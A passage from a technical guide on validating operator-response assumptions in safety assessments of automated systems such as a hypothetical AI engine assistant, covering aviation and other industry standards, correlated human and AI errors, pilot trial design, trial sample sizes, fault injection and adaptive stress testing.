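Manufacturers have developed some methods themselves. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), human-factors specialists from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) observed that no guidance explained how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. They called for an industry method for validating, documenting and tracing those assumptions. In December 2024 GAMA released a method for predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it released one for choosing representative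 pilots for tests. These methods are useful, but manufacturers don't have to use them, and an industry group has an obvious interest in keeping them under industry control.

### All or nothing in aviation

The FAA's 2024 circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, which also contains the severity limits, allows a manufacturer to rely on the crew only after verifying that the system gives the necessary warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests for complex situations.

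The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the crew can recognise the warning and respond without an excessive workload, the manufacturer may treat the response as successful, which in effect assumes a pilot failure rate of zero. If the crew can't respond satisfactorily, the failure rate is in effect assumed to be too high to rely on the pilot, and the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

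A reasonable argument for this approach is that a figure such as 1% can look scientific when it is really a guess, and refusing such figures pressures manufacturers to improve weak designs. But it also means that a response that succeeds 90% of the time could receive full credit if the reviewers consider it reasonable to expect. An FAA and industry study reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by then, and asked the FAA to re-examine the assumptions its guidance allowed.

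The circular also lets manufacturers assume, for these checks, that the warning system is fully working apart from the failures it is reporting. This assumption is convenient to start with but not enough for assessing an emergency system, because the burst duct in the earlier example could also damage the display wiring.

An FAA decision from October 2026 shows how regulators still rely on the operator. Mint's *Boeing 737 Max 10 certification gets boost* reports that a software fault on some 737 MAX aircraft could switch the autopilot to a simpler way of controlling pitch when pilots abandoned a landing. The FAA judged this "not a safety concern" because the pilots keep full control and the displays are clear. But the fault also significantly increases the pilots' workload when they are already busy. The FAA may well be right, since the aeroplane remains easy to control, but its conclusion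 depends on pilots coping with the extra work. An assessor would want to know which other alerts the crews faced in any tests of this.

### Limits in other industries

Nuclear engineers assign probabilities to operator errors. In human reliability analysis, an analyst breaks a task into steps such as noticing a problem, diagnosing it and acting, then estimates the chance of failure at each step. The analyst adjusts these estimates for stress, training and the quality of the displays.

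How far a design can rely on operators depends heavily on how much time they have. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator gives nominal probabilities that a control-room team will fail to diagnose a single abnormal event in the time available. The probability of failure is 100% within one minute, 10% within ten minutes and 1% within 20 minutes. These values came largely from expert judgement. Many nuclear designers also follow a simpler rule that the plant must stay safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without help from the operators.

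The pilot in the earlier engine example had 100 seconds, which would earn little credit under the nuclear figures and none under the 30-minute rule. Neither applies directly to a cockpit, because pilots practise responding to engine failures within seconds, while reactor operators often have to diagnose a slow and complicated process. But credit should still depend on the time available, and an assessment that gives the same credit for a response in 10 seconds as for one in 10 minutes is probably wrong.

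Assessors of chemical plants and refineries often count an operator who answers an alarm as one layer of protection. IEC 61511, the industry's main standard for safety systems, caps the credit for a layer at a tenfold reduction in risk if it depends on the ordinary control system, including its alarms. With that cap, the rate of the engine assistant's fault would fall from 1 in 100,000 hours to 1 in a million, however well the pilot performed in trials, and would still be ten times over the hazardous limit.

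These assessors also require each layer to be independent of the event that caused the danger. If a failed sensor both causes the dangerous condition and feeds the alarm, they give no credit for an operator who relies on that alarm. Applying this rule would have exposed the weakness in the 737 MAX assessment, since the sensor that set off MCAS also produced the misleading warnings.

Carmakers grade each failure into broad classes under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The classes are based on controllability, which is the ability of the driver or other people nearby to avoid harm.

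| Class | Who can usually avoid harm | Required rigour for the most severe harm in the most common driving situations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers or other road users | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D, the strictest |

A further class, C0, covers failures that people can generally control, and these do not need to be assigned one of these levels. For the other classes, a skilled driver can lower the required rigour by a step or two, but the failure must still be assessed. A driver who would avoid harm 89% of the time does not lower it. The weakness is that someone still has to decide whether a failure belongs in C1 or C3, and an optimistic guess has the same effect as an optimistic percentage.

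A cap similar to the process industry's seems a sensible default for the engine assistant. An assessor could allow a larger credit only after trials with realistic alerts, and no credit if the pilot depends on the same sensor as the assistant.

### When people and AI miss the same things

The case for relying on an operator often assumes that people and machines make different mistakes, so each will catch the other's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about AI models that look for hazards in laboratories. A benchmark's developers had judged current models unsafe for this work because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour replies that a weak model can still be useful alongside a researcher, because a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it.

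In one of Radpour's examples, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%:

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%.

The AI misses more hazards than the person does, but adding it cuts the number missed by more than half. The benefit looks even greater when the person is tired. If a tired person misses half the hazards and the AI misses 30%, the pair would miss 15%.

This multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent. Correlation measures how strongly they tend to occur on the same cases, with 0 meaning no linear association, which for yes-or-no errors like these means independence. If the correlation is 0.3, the pair misses

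0.08 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.139, or about 14%.

The person would then miss about 35% of the hazards the AI missed, but only 10% of those the AI caught. At a correlation of about 0.61, the AI would miss every hazard the person missed, and the pair would do no better than the person alone.

The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning from the AI. If the person heeds only 70% of the warnings about hazards they would otherwise have missed, and the correlation is 0.3, the pair would miss about 16% of hazards. The AI's benefit would shrink from 12 percentage points to 4.

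Radpour acknowledges both problems and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case. But the paper also claims that when an AI only advises or checks, its errors remain largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, and it doesn't measure the overlap. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is encouraging evidence that a person with AI support can do better than a person alone, but it doesn't show how correlated their errors are without the AI's own error rate, or what would happen in an emergency.

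Emergencies tend to produce correlation because some cases are hard for both the person and the machine. In this invented example, their errors are independent within each kind of case:

| | Share of cases | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 80% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Emergencies | 20% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| All cases | 100% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The overall error rates are the same as Radpour's, but the pair misses 12% of cases instead of 8%. In emergencies, it misses nearly half. An assessor who measured both error rates mainly in ordinary conditions and multiplied them would be badly wrong about the emergencies the system exists to handle.

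There are several reasons to expect this pattern. Pilots get little practice with rare emergencies, and models get little training data on them. A damaged sensor can mislead both the pilot and the model at once. Emergencies also bring extra alerts and tasks, which leave the pilot less time to check the model.

The person and the AI can also influence each other. A busy pilot who sees the AI's warning "left engine overheating" may look for signs that confirm it and overlook evidence that the right engine is the hot one. The pilot might have found the mistake if the display had shown only the temperatures. The check would be more independent if the pilot made a judgment before seeing the AI's, but there may be no time for that.

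If an AI assistant can cut off an engine's fuel, a false alarm can cause an accident. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the pilot would fail to catch needless interventions as well as missed ones. Radpour regards false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger, which may be fair for an AI that only prints warnings in a laboratory.

The most useful figure is the pilot's failure rate in cases the assistant gets wrong. To estimate it, developers can collect the assistant's mistakes, recreate them in a simulator with the alerts that would accompany them, and count how many the pilots catch. If pilots catch 95% of randomly chosen errors but only 60% of the assistant's own, the operator credit should be based on the 60% figure.

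### Recording each assumption

An assessor can start by finding every failure in the hazard assessment that was given a lower severity class or a lower rate because someone is expected to respond. Each of these ratings depends on an assumption about the operator, even if nobody has written it down. The assessor should state that assumption precisely enough to test, including who must notice what, what they must do, how long they have and what else will be happening.

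The next step is to record where the assumption came from, because a simulator trial, service experience, an expert's opinion and a sentence in a regulator's guidance are very different sources. Boeing's four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, which made them acceptable to the regulator but was not evidence that pilots would behave as assumed.

The assessor then supposes that the assumption is false and grades the failure again, once with the operator doing nothing and once with the operator doing the most plausible wrong thing. Here is part of such a record for the engine assistant, with invented entries:

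| Assumption | Source | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot notices the countdown within five seconds | Designers' judgement | A needless shutdown goes ahead, which may be hazardous just after take-off |
| The pilot stops 99% of needless shutdowns | Simulator trial with no other alerts | At 60%, the rate rises from 1 in 10 million hours to 1 in 250,000 |
| The pilot can tell which engine is overheating | Display uses the assistant's own sensors | The assistant stops the healthy engine, which may be catastrophic |
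| The pilot completes the remaining steps after handback | Checklist training | Fuel continues to flow to a damaged engine |

If a false assumption would make the failure catastrophic, the assessor should check whether a single fault could then cause that failure. The display in the third row fails this check because one bad sensor could mislead both the assistant and the pilot. Giving the display its own temperature sensor would help more than another hour of pilot training.

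If the result is a rate, the assessor should repeat the calculation with operator failure rates of perhaps 1%, 10% and 40%. If the design is acceptable at all three rates, the assumption about the operator needs little further work. If it is acceptable only at 1%, the developers need strong evidence for that figure or a design that depends less on the pilot. GAMA's specialists recommend matching the amount of validation to how critical the crew's task is, how confident the assessor is in the assumed response, and how new and complex the design is. They also advise testing the response together with the other cockpit systems, including those the new design leaves unchanged.

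The record should remain in use after approval. The FAA's (2022) response to a special committee on aircraft certification lists a recommendation that manufacturers share their safety assumptions with aircraft operators, whose experience can then help to check them. For the engine assistant, an airline would need to know that the assessment assumes pilots will stop 99% of needless shutdowns. If its pilots failed to stop two of the first five needless shutdowns, the airline could report that the assumption did not hold, without waiting for an accident.

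## Measuring how operators respond under stress

The record of assumptions for the engine assistant includes a claim that pilots will stop 99% of needless shutdowns. Pilots might well do that in a simulator if they know a shutdown is coming and have nothing else to do, but the same pilots might do much worse on an ordinary flight.

A NASA psychologist, Steve Casner, and two airline pilots tested this difference on 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly in a simulator when the emergencies matched those they had practised. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, they frequently struggled or made critical errors. An assessor who tested only the familiar versions would have missed these problems. The society's account gives no error counts or response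 times, so assessors can't derive a figure for operator credit from it.

### Startle, surprise, overload and loss of practice

"Stress" covers several problems that need different remedies. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A slow loss of oil pressure can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud alarm can startle a pilot who was expecting it. The table shows how these and two other problems might affect the engine assistant's pilot.

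| Problem | Example | Likely effect | Remedy to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | A fire bell rings without warning | Thinking and fine control get worse for a short time | A quieter first alert, with no decision needed in the first seconds |
| Surprise | The assistant starts to stop an engine that the pilot thought was healthy | The pilot needs time to work out what is happening, or acts on a wrong explanation | A display of the readings behind the action |
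| Overload | The countdown begins during a turn and a radio call | The pilot does some tasks late, badly or not at all | Fewer tasks and alerts at once |
| Loss of practice | The pilot last practised an engine shutdown 11 months ago | The pilot forgets steps and flies less accurately | More frequent and more varied practice |

*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. A ten-second countdown could therefore run out before a startled pilot has understood it, so the assistant should not treat the pilot's silence as agreement. In the slower of the two invented engine failures, the pilot has 100 seconds, which would leave 70 after a 30-second impairment. In the faster one, the pilot has only 10 seconds, so the assessor should probably give no credit for a veto.

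Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to measure the effect of surprise by putting 20 airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, through the same simulated stall twice. (In a stall, the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle.) The pilots knew one stall was coming. For the other, the researchers told them that the session had moved on to motion illusions, then asked them to rate their sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second.

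The researchers scored each pilot on four parts of the recovery procedure. Fourteen of the 20 pilots got fewer parts right when surprised than when they expected the stall, and none got more right. Five of them got three fewer. The average drop was 1.35 parts, although every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Some of the drop may be due to distraction, because the pilots looked away from the instruments to the sickness scale. Several pilots also missed parts of the procedure when they expected the stall, and more training might have made them less vulnerable to surprise.

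Practice can't cover every emergency, however. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, argue that advanced aircraft can now get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each one. A trial can't cover them all either, so it makes sense to choose different kinds of emergency: one with a clear alarm, one that develops quietly and one in which the instruments give conflicting readings.

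### Choosing the pilots

A manufacturer's own test pilots are often the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but they may respond very differently from the pilots who will use the system. *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains.

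| Failure | How the pilot could tell | Mean time, test pilots | Mean time, airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after take-off | Flashing and spoken warning | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed stabiliser on approach | Warning on a display | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Unreliable airspeed in the climb | The pilot had to notice that the speed made no sense | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The two groups were about equally quick when a warning told them what was wrong, but the airline pilots took much longer than the test pilots when they had to work it out themselves. The time in the last row runs from the blockage of the speed sensors until the pilot levelled the aircraft. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and flying the aircraft, so it is not comparable with the time needed to press a cancel button. The test pilots also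 had more flying hours (10,682 on average, against 7,252), so their special training may not explain the whole gap.

Suppose a designer watched only the test pilots and allowed 40 seconds for a response to unreliable airspeed. If response times follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Zheng and colleagues measured, about 1 in 200 test pilots would be too slow, compared with about 65% of airline pilots. These shares are rough because each group had only eight pilots, but they show why an assessor needs to know how long the slower ordinary pilots take, rather than how long good pilots take on average.

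GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) ranks operational pilots, who work for airlines and other customers, as the first choice of subjects for certification tests, and the test pilots who help to develop aircraft as the last. It suggests almost the reverse order for evaluations early in development, though operational pilots should move up if the aim is to check assumptions about users. A test pilot who worked on the design or the test scenarios should not take part as a subject.

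GAMA also recommends including both captains and first officers, some with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000. Where practicable, the pilots should come from two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. If researchers are studying one member of a two-pilot crew, the other can be a "confederate" who follows a script. The engine assistant works with a single pilot, but the researchers could script the air traffic controller so that every participant gets the same radio calls at the same moments.

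GAMA wants participants to have enough training that their mistakes can't be blamed on a lack of it. That is sensible when the aim is to find faults in a display, but operator credit also has to cover a pilot who last trained months ago.

A study by Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, suggests how much recent training can help. Jackman reports that Gillen tested 40 two-pilot airline crews, some of which first had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice on what to do when startled. Evaluators scored the crews from 1 to 5, where 3 meets the FAA's standard for airline pilots.

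| Scenario | Untrained crews | Trained crews |
|---|---|---|
| Iced-over speed sensors at high altitude | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.72 (11 crews) |
| Landing-gear warning with limited fuel | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) |

After one hour of training, the average crew went from just below the standard to well above it. Gillen proposed further research on whether the benefit lasts. Until someone does that research, a trial that trains pilots on the day of the test is likely to measure something close to their best performance. In a trial of the engine assistant, one group could train six months before the test.

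### Keeping the emergency unexpected

Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to break. Zheng and colleagues told their participants to deal with unexpected events using the alarms, displays and manual, which presumably put them on their guard. The times measured in the study may therefore be shorter than they would be on real flights, even for the airline pilots.

A cover story helps keep pilots from expecting the engine assistant to act. The researchers could invite them to assess a new navigation display on a 90-minute flight, and have the assistant act at a different point for each pilot. On some flights, it should not act. Participants need to consent before the flight to the researchers withholding some details, and should hear the full purpose afterwards. They also need to keep the purpose from colleagues who have not yet flown, because pilots at one airline talk to each other.

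A good cover story can fail, so researchers should check whether participants expected the event. After the surprise flight, Landman and colleagues asked their 20 pilots whether they had expected an upset at that point, and all said no. Landman's group notes that Casner's team did not report such a check, which makes it harder to attribute the 747 pilots' errors to surprise.

Each pilot can be properly surprised only once or twice. If 20 pilots each handle four failures, the trial produces 80 responses, but only each pilot's first response, 20 in all, comes from someone who was not already looking for trouble. GAMA warns that repeated failures can also tire pilots, reduce their confidence and teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

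The trial also has to include shutdowns that the pilot ought to allow, because a high cancellation rate for needless shutdowns doesn't show that pilots can tell them from justified ones. Suppose that 18 of 20 pilots (90%) cancel a needless shutdown, and 16 of another 20 cancel a justified one. The pilots are then cancelling nearly every shutdown, and their veto would turn many justified interventions into missed ones.

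### Alarms, competing tasks and fatigue

The pilot should face every alarm that the failure would set off, which did not happen in Boeing's original 737 MAX tests. The simplest way to produce all the alarms is to simulate the failed part itself. A simulated burst duct, for example, would produce bad temperature readings as well as the countdown.

The pilot should also have a realistic amount of other work. Gillen's landing-gear scenario is a good model because the pressure builds up through a series of ordinary events. Bad weather put the crew into a holding pattern. They left it with about 55 minutes of fuel and then had to abandon the approach because of the gear warning.

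Researchers often leave fatigue out of their studies. Zheng and colleagues ran their sessions between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. with pilots who said they were well rested, and Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who expected to be jet-lagged. Both choices make it easier to isolate the effect under study, but the results provide little evidence of how a pilot would respond at the end of a night flight. Some trials of the engine assistant should take place after a full working day or in the early morning, with a record of how long each pilot has been awake.

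Testing these conditions one at a time can be misleading, because their effects may do more than add up. The following success rates are invented:

| | Quiet flight | Busy flight |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot expects the shutdown | 98% | 92% |
| Pilot does not expect it | 90% | 60% |

In this example, surprise alone lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, and a busy flight alone lowers it by 6. If the two effects added up, 84% of surprised and busy pilots would succeed, but only 60% do. Testing all four combinations of surprise and workload would show the cause, but it needs four groups of pilots. If the developers can test only one group, they should test surprised and busy pilots, since those are the pilots they are claiming credit for.

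### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

The stall experiment could support opposite conclusions. All 20 surprised pilots recovered the aircraft, so a manufacturer might report a 100% success rate. But 14 of them followed the procedure less well than when they expected the stall, so a critic might report, just as accurately, that surprise impaired most pilots. An assessor should therefore require the researchers to define success in writing before the first pilot flies.

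For the engine assistant, the definition might require the pilot to cancel a needless shutdown before the fuel valve closes, keep the aircraft within 300 feet of its assigned altitude, and not touch the other engine's controls. The researchers should also decide how to treat awkward cases, such as a pilot who cancels correctly but by accident, or a simulator breakdown mid-session.

Research on cars shows why response speed alone is a poor measure. A conditionally automated car drives itself but asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on such requests. Vibrations in the seat made drivers take over sooner, but in one study this came with less steady steering.

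Other experiments in the review compared ways of giving the warning. Drivers took over better when the request combined sight, sound and touch than when it used only one of these. Two-stage warnings left drivers less stressed and more aware of the situation than single alerts did. A two-stage warning might suit the engine assistant, which could announce that the left engine is getting hot before it starts a countdown. These results are better evidence for choosing a warning than for estimating how often people will respond to it, because the ranking may hold even if every driver in the experiments was quicker than a driver on a long motorway journey would be.

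### Measuring workload

A pilot in a trial may stop a needless shutdown but have so little attention to spare that one more radio call would have caused a failure. Success rates don't measure this, so researchers also try to measure workload.

The most common method is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. In the weighted version, they also compare these six items in pairs to show which mattered most. The questionnaire is cheap and doesn't interrupt the task. But it relies on memory, gives one score for the whole period, which can hide ten seconds of extreme workload, and can't detect that an operator forgot to do a task.

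Researchers can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on. If the pilot responds later or misses some lights, the main task is probably taking more of their attention. This shows how workload changes from moment to moment. But the secondary task adds work, and a sensible pilot may ignore it in an emergency. The method works better when the secondary task is something pilots already do, such as answering the radio.

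Physical measurements avoid both problems but are hard to interpret. In the stall experiment, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) increased more when the stall was a surprise. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not the pilots expected the stall, so heart rate alone would not have shown an effect of surprise. In the A320 study, pilots blinked least and held their gaze longest during the wind shear, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign of the heaviest workload. Yet they blinked most during the airspeed failure, when they responded most slowly and held the correct pitch angle less accurately than in the wind shear. Blinking may reflect how hard people are looking more than how well they understand what they see.

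Workload is different from situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing the simulator and asking people questions, or by having them rate their own awareness afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the questions measured what people knew, while the ratings had more to do with how confident they felt.

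In their own experiment, eighteen postgraduate students and research staff monitored simulated self-driving cars and drones using screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of an approaching hazard, or both. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle after about ten seconds. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, then rated their awareness and workload.

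| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest, and the differences in workload between the three displays were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is sufficient for hazard awareness. That seems too strong, because their analysis compares how aware people felt, not how accurately they reported the hazards. Someone with a vest and no screens may feel well informed because they have less to keep track of.

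The finding that the vest added no workload is also weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated that the experiment had only about a 39% chance of detecting a workload difference as large as the one they observed between displays. Conditions were also easy, since a sound announced each hazard, nobody had a time limit, and the participants had nothing else to do. The experiment is useful for deciding which displays to investigate further, but assessors can't use it to predict how a remote operator would respond to one hazard after three quiet hours.

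### How many pilots a trial needs

Suppose that 20 surprised pilots each face one needless shutdown and all 20 stop it. The true success rate could still be well below 100%. If it were 86%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

0.86²⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at least about 86% of such pilots would succeed. If one of the 20 fails, the lower bound drops to 78%. In general, if all n pilots succeed, the trial shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least p, provided pⁿ is no more than 0.05. The table gives the number of pilots needed.

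| Success rate to show | Pilots needed if none fail | Pilots needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Supporting the engine assistant's claim of 99% would require testing 299 surprised pilots without a single failure, which few developers could afford. A claim of 90% would require 29. This is a practical reason for the process industry to cap operator credit at a tenfold reduction in risk, which is about the most that a trial of ordinary size can support.

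Developers should also plan for the possibility that a good system fails the trial by chance. If 97% of pilots would really succeed, the chance that 59 in a row do so is only about 17%, and even at 99% it is about 55%. A developer who wants a good chance of showing a 95% success rate therefore needs a larger trial that allows for some failures, and has to fix the number of pilots and the number of allowed failures in advance. Adding pilots after each failure until the result looks acceptable would make the calculation meaningless.

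Several responses from one pilot are worth less than the same number from different pilots, because someone who misunderstands the display once will probably misunderstand it again. If the correlation between a pilot's responses is 0.5, then 80 responses from 20 pilots carry about as much information as

80 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 32 independent ones.

GAMA recommends three to five crews for certification tests, and more than three for designs that are new, complex or highly integrated. If all five crews succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is only 55%, and if all three succeed in a three-crew test, it is 37%. Tests this small, like the four-pilot Cranfield study, are mainly useful for finding problems, and they reliably find only common ones. If 30% of crews would misread a display, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five crews will misread it. If only 5% would,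 the chance is 23%.

### Simulator trials and flight records

Flight records avoid the simulator's main weakness because the crews did not know that an emergency was coming. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, which runs the FAA's research and development centre. The researchers searched data from 30 million flights over five years for stalls and for cases in which two aircraft came too close together, and found 16,000 flight records, about one flight in 1,900.

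The researchers used the alerts, button presses and control movements stored by recorders on these aircraft to measure how long each step of the recovery took, whether the crew did the steps in the right order and how much time it had. They then estimated the probability that a crew would fail because it ran out of time, made a mistake or both. This is close to what an assessor needs for operator credit, and the FAA has so far considered such probabilities infeasible to calculate. But McCollum's article, which MITRE itself published, gives none of the resulting figures, and the team was still looking for outside organisations to check its models.

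Records cover only emergencies that happened on equipment already in service, so they contain no data on a new engine assistant. How researchers select records can also distort the result. Suppose 1,000 crews let their speed fall too low and 990 of them correct it early. A search for stalls would find only the other ten, and those crews may already have been unusually tired or distracted.

It is also hard to tell from a record why a pilot did something. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 collision-avoidance instructions in US radar data. They counted a pilot as complying if, within 15 seconds, the aircraft was climbing or descending as instructed at 400 feet per minute or more. A pilot who did not comply may have been too busy, or may have seen the other aircraft and correctly judged that there was no danger.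 They cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of such instructions went to aircraft already safely separated in altitude. Most of the radars also updated only every 4.6 seconds, too slowly to measure how long pilots took to react.

Large sets of records can still show how the response varies with the situation, which a small trial can't. Londner and Moss used their records to estimate a separate probability of response for each type of encounter. When they put these estimates into simulations of dangerous encounters, they found that the usual models, which treat all encounters alike, may underestimate the risk of collision.

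An assessor can use records of real responses to correct the results of a simulator trial. In an invented case, pilots take an average of 20 seconds to respond to an engine warning in the simulator, while flight records show an average of 30 seconds for the same warning, which is already in service. Pilots therefore take 1.5 times as long in flight. If the slowest 5% of pilots in the engine assistant's trial need at least 60 seconds to stop a needless shutdown, the assessor should expect them to need at least 90 in flight. That leaves at most 10 of the 100 seconds available in the slower engine failure. The ratio may not be exactly the same for different warnings, so a margin that small is probably not enough.

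## Testing the system in rare conditions

A trial with pilots can cover only a few emergencies. If the engine assistant fails when a sensor sticks during a steep climb, the trial won't reveal the problem unless it includes that case. Developers therefore need to run cheaper tests first to decide which cases are worth testing with pilots.

A sensible sequence starts from the hazard analysis. Each unsafe command and common cause on the assessor's list becomes at least one test scenario, with a starting condition, a fault and a definition of failure. The developers inject these faults into a simulation, first one at a time and then in combination, and use a search algorithm to look for failures that nobody listed. They then repeat selected cases on real equipment, and finally test the system with operators present. Each step costs more per case than the one before, so it covers fewer cases.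 An unexpected result at a late step can force the developers to repeat earlier ones. If the real fuel valve closes more slowly than the simulated one, for example, they have to correct the simulator and run the search again.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. For the engine assistant, testers might freeze a temperature reading, cut a wire or delay a message between two computers.

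A test is better if it injects the cause of a problem rather than its symptoms. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason in *SREGym*, a set of test problems for AI systems that repair computer services. If a testing tool is discarding a service's network messages, the only way to repair the service is to stop the tool, so the test contains no real defect to find. Boeing's original simulator tests of the 737 MAX had a related weakness, because they moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the fault that would make it move.

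Testers also need to check each fault before using it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), another set of tests for service-repair systems, includes a fault only if injecting it reproduces the intended failure and the service can recover afterwards. Otherwise, a system might pass because the fault never took effect, or fail because no correct response existed.

Some faults do serious harm only when they occur together. In one SREGym problem, a hotel-booking service waits only 50 milliseconds for each reply, retries up to 30 times and receives 3,000 requests a second. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the shortage has ended. A tester who injected only the shortage might see the service slow down and then recover.

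Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Suppose the engine assistant's developers have 40 faults to test in six phases of flight, with ten possible delays between one fault and the next. The 40 faults form 780 pairs:

780 × 6 × 10 = 46,800 runs, or about a month at one minute each.

They also form 9,880 groups of three, each with two delays:

9,880 × 6 × 10 × 10 = 5.9 million runs, or about 11 years.

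Groups of four would take about 1,000 years. Faster computers help, but the developers still need a way to choose which combinations to run.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances and learns from the results. An early use was on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) recount in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Applied to the engine assistant, it would work like this:

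1. The simulator starts a flight in which the left engine is beginning to overheat.
2. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error, a gust or a movement of the throttle by the pilot. The developers have given each disturbance an assumed probability.
3. The simulator moves forward to the next decision, with the assistant responding as it would in flight.
4. The algorithm receives a penalty for the disturbance it chose, which is larger if the disturbance was improbable.
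5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the assistant fails or the flight ends. If it fails, the algorithm receives a reward (or at least no further penalty). If it does not, the algorithm receives a penalty based on how far the flight was from a failure, for example the number of seconds the assistant had to spare.
6. After many flights, the algorithm has learned to choose disturbances that score well, and it returns the likeliest path to failure that it has found.

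The penalty in step 4 is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how likely the whole sequence is, provided each probability accounts for what has already happened. Suppose one path to failure needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and another needs a single sensor fault with a probability of 1 in a million. The first path scores 3 × ln(1/20) = −9.0 and the second scores ln(1/1,000,000) = −13.8. The algorithm ranks the first path higher, although more has to go wrong, because its probability is 1 in 8,000.

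The ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. If the sensor fault actually occurs once in 1,000 flights, it is the more likely path and the algorithm has ranked the two wrongly. The most likely path is only one of many, so its probability is not the system's failure rate. By design, the algorithm makes problems more common in its runs than they are in service, so estimating a failure rate from those runs requires a correction, such as importance sampling.

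### A search for ship collisions

Sitorus and colleagues applied this method to a simulated ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The search algorithm steered two other ships and could give each up to five new waypoints, with each turn limited to 30 degrees. After ten million training steps, the researchers' main algorithm caused a collision in 68 of 100 prepared traffic situations.

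The avoidance system followed fixed rules. When it detected a threat, it cut the throttle to half and turned the ship right by a fixed angle. It could respond to only one ship at a time, so a second could approach while it dealt with the first. Only the search had a learned component, so the result is evidence about the testing method and supports few conclusions about how a trained avoidance system would fail.

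The 68% figure is not a collision rate, because the experiment mainly tested whether the search could exploit a known weakness. The researchers already knew that the system could handle only one ship at a time. The other ships had no avoidance systems, and the algorithm was rewarded for steering them towards an interception. "Likely" also had a narrow meaning, because the algorithm lost points for abrupt changes of direction, judged against an assumed bell curve rather than records of real traffic. The results include no comparison with ships that kept to their original routes or turned at random, so we can't tell how many of the 68 collisions would have happened without the search.

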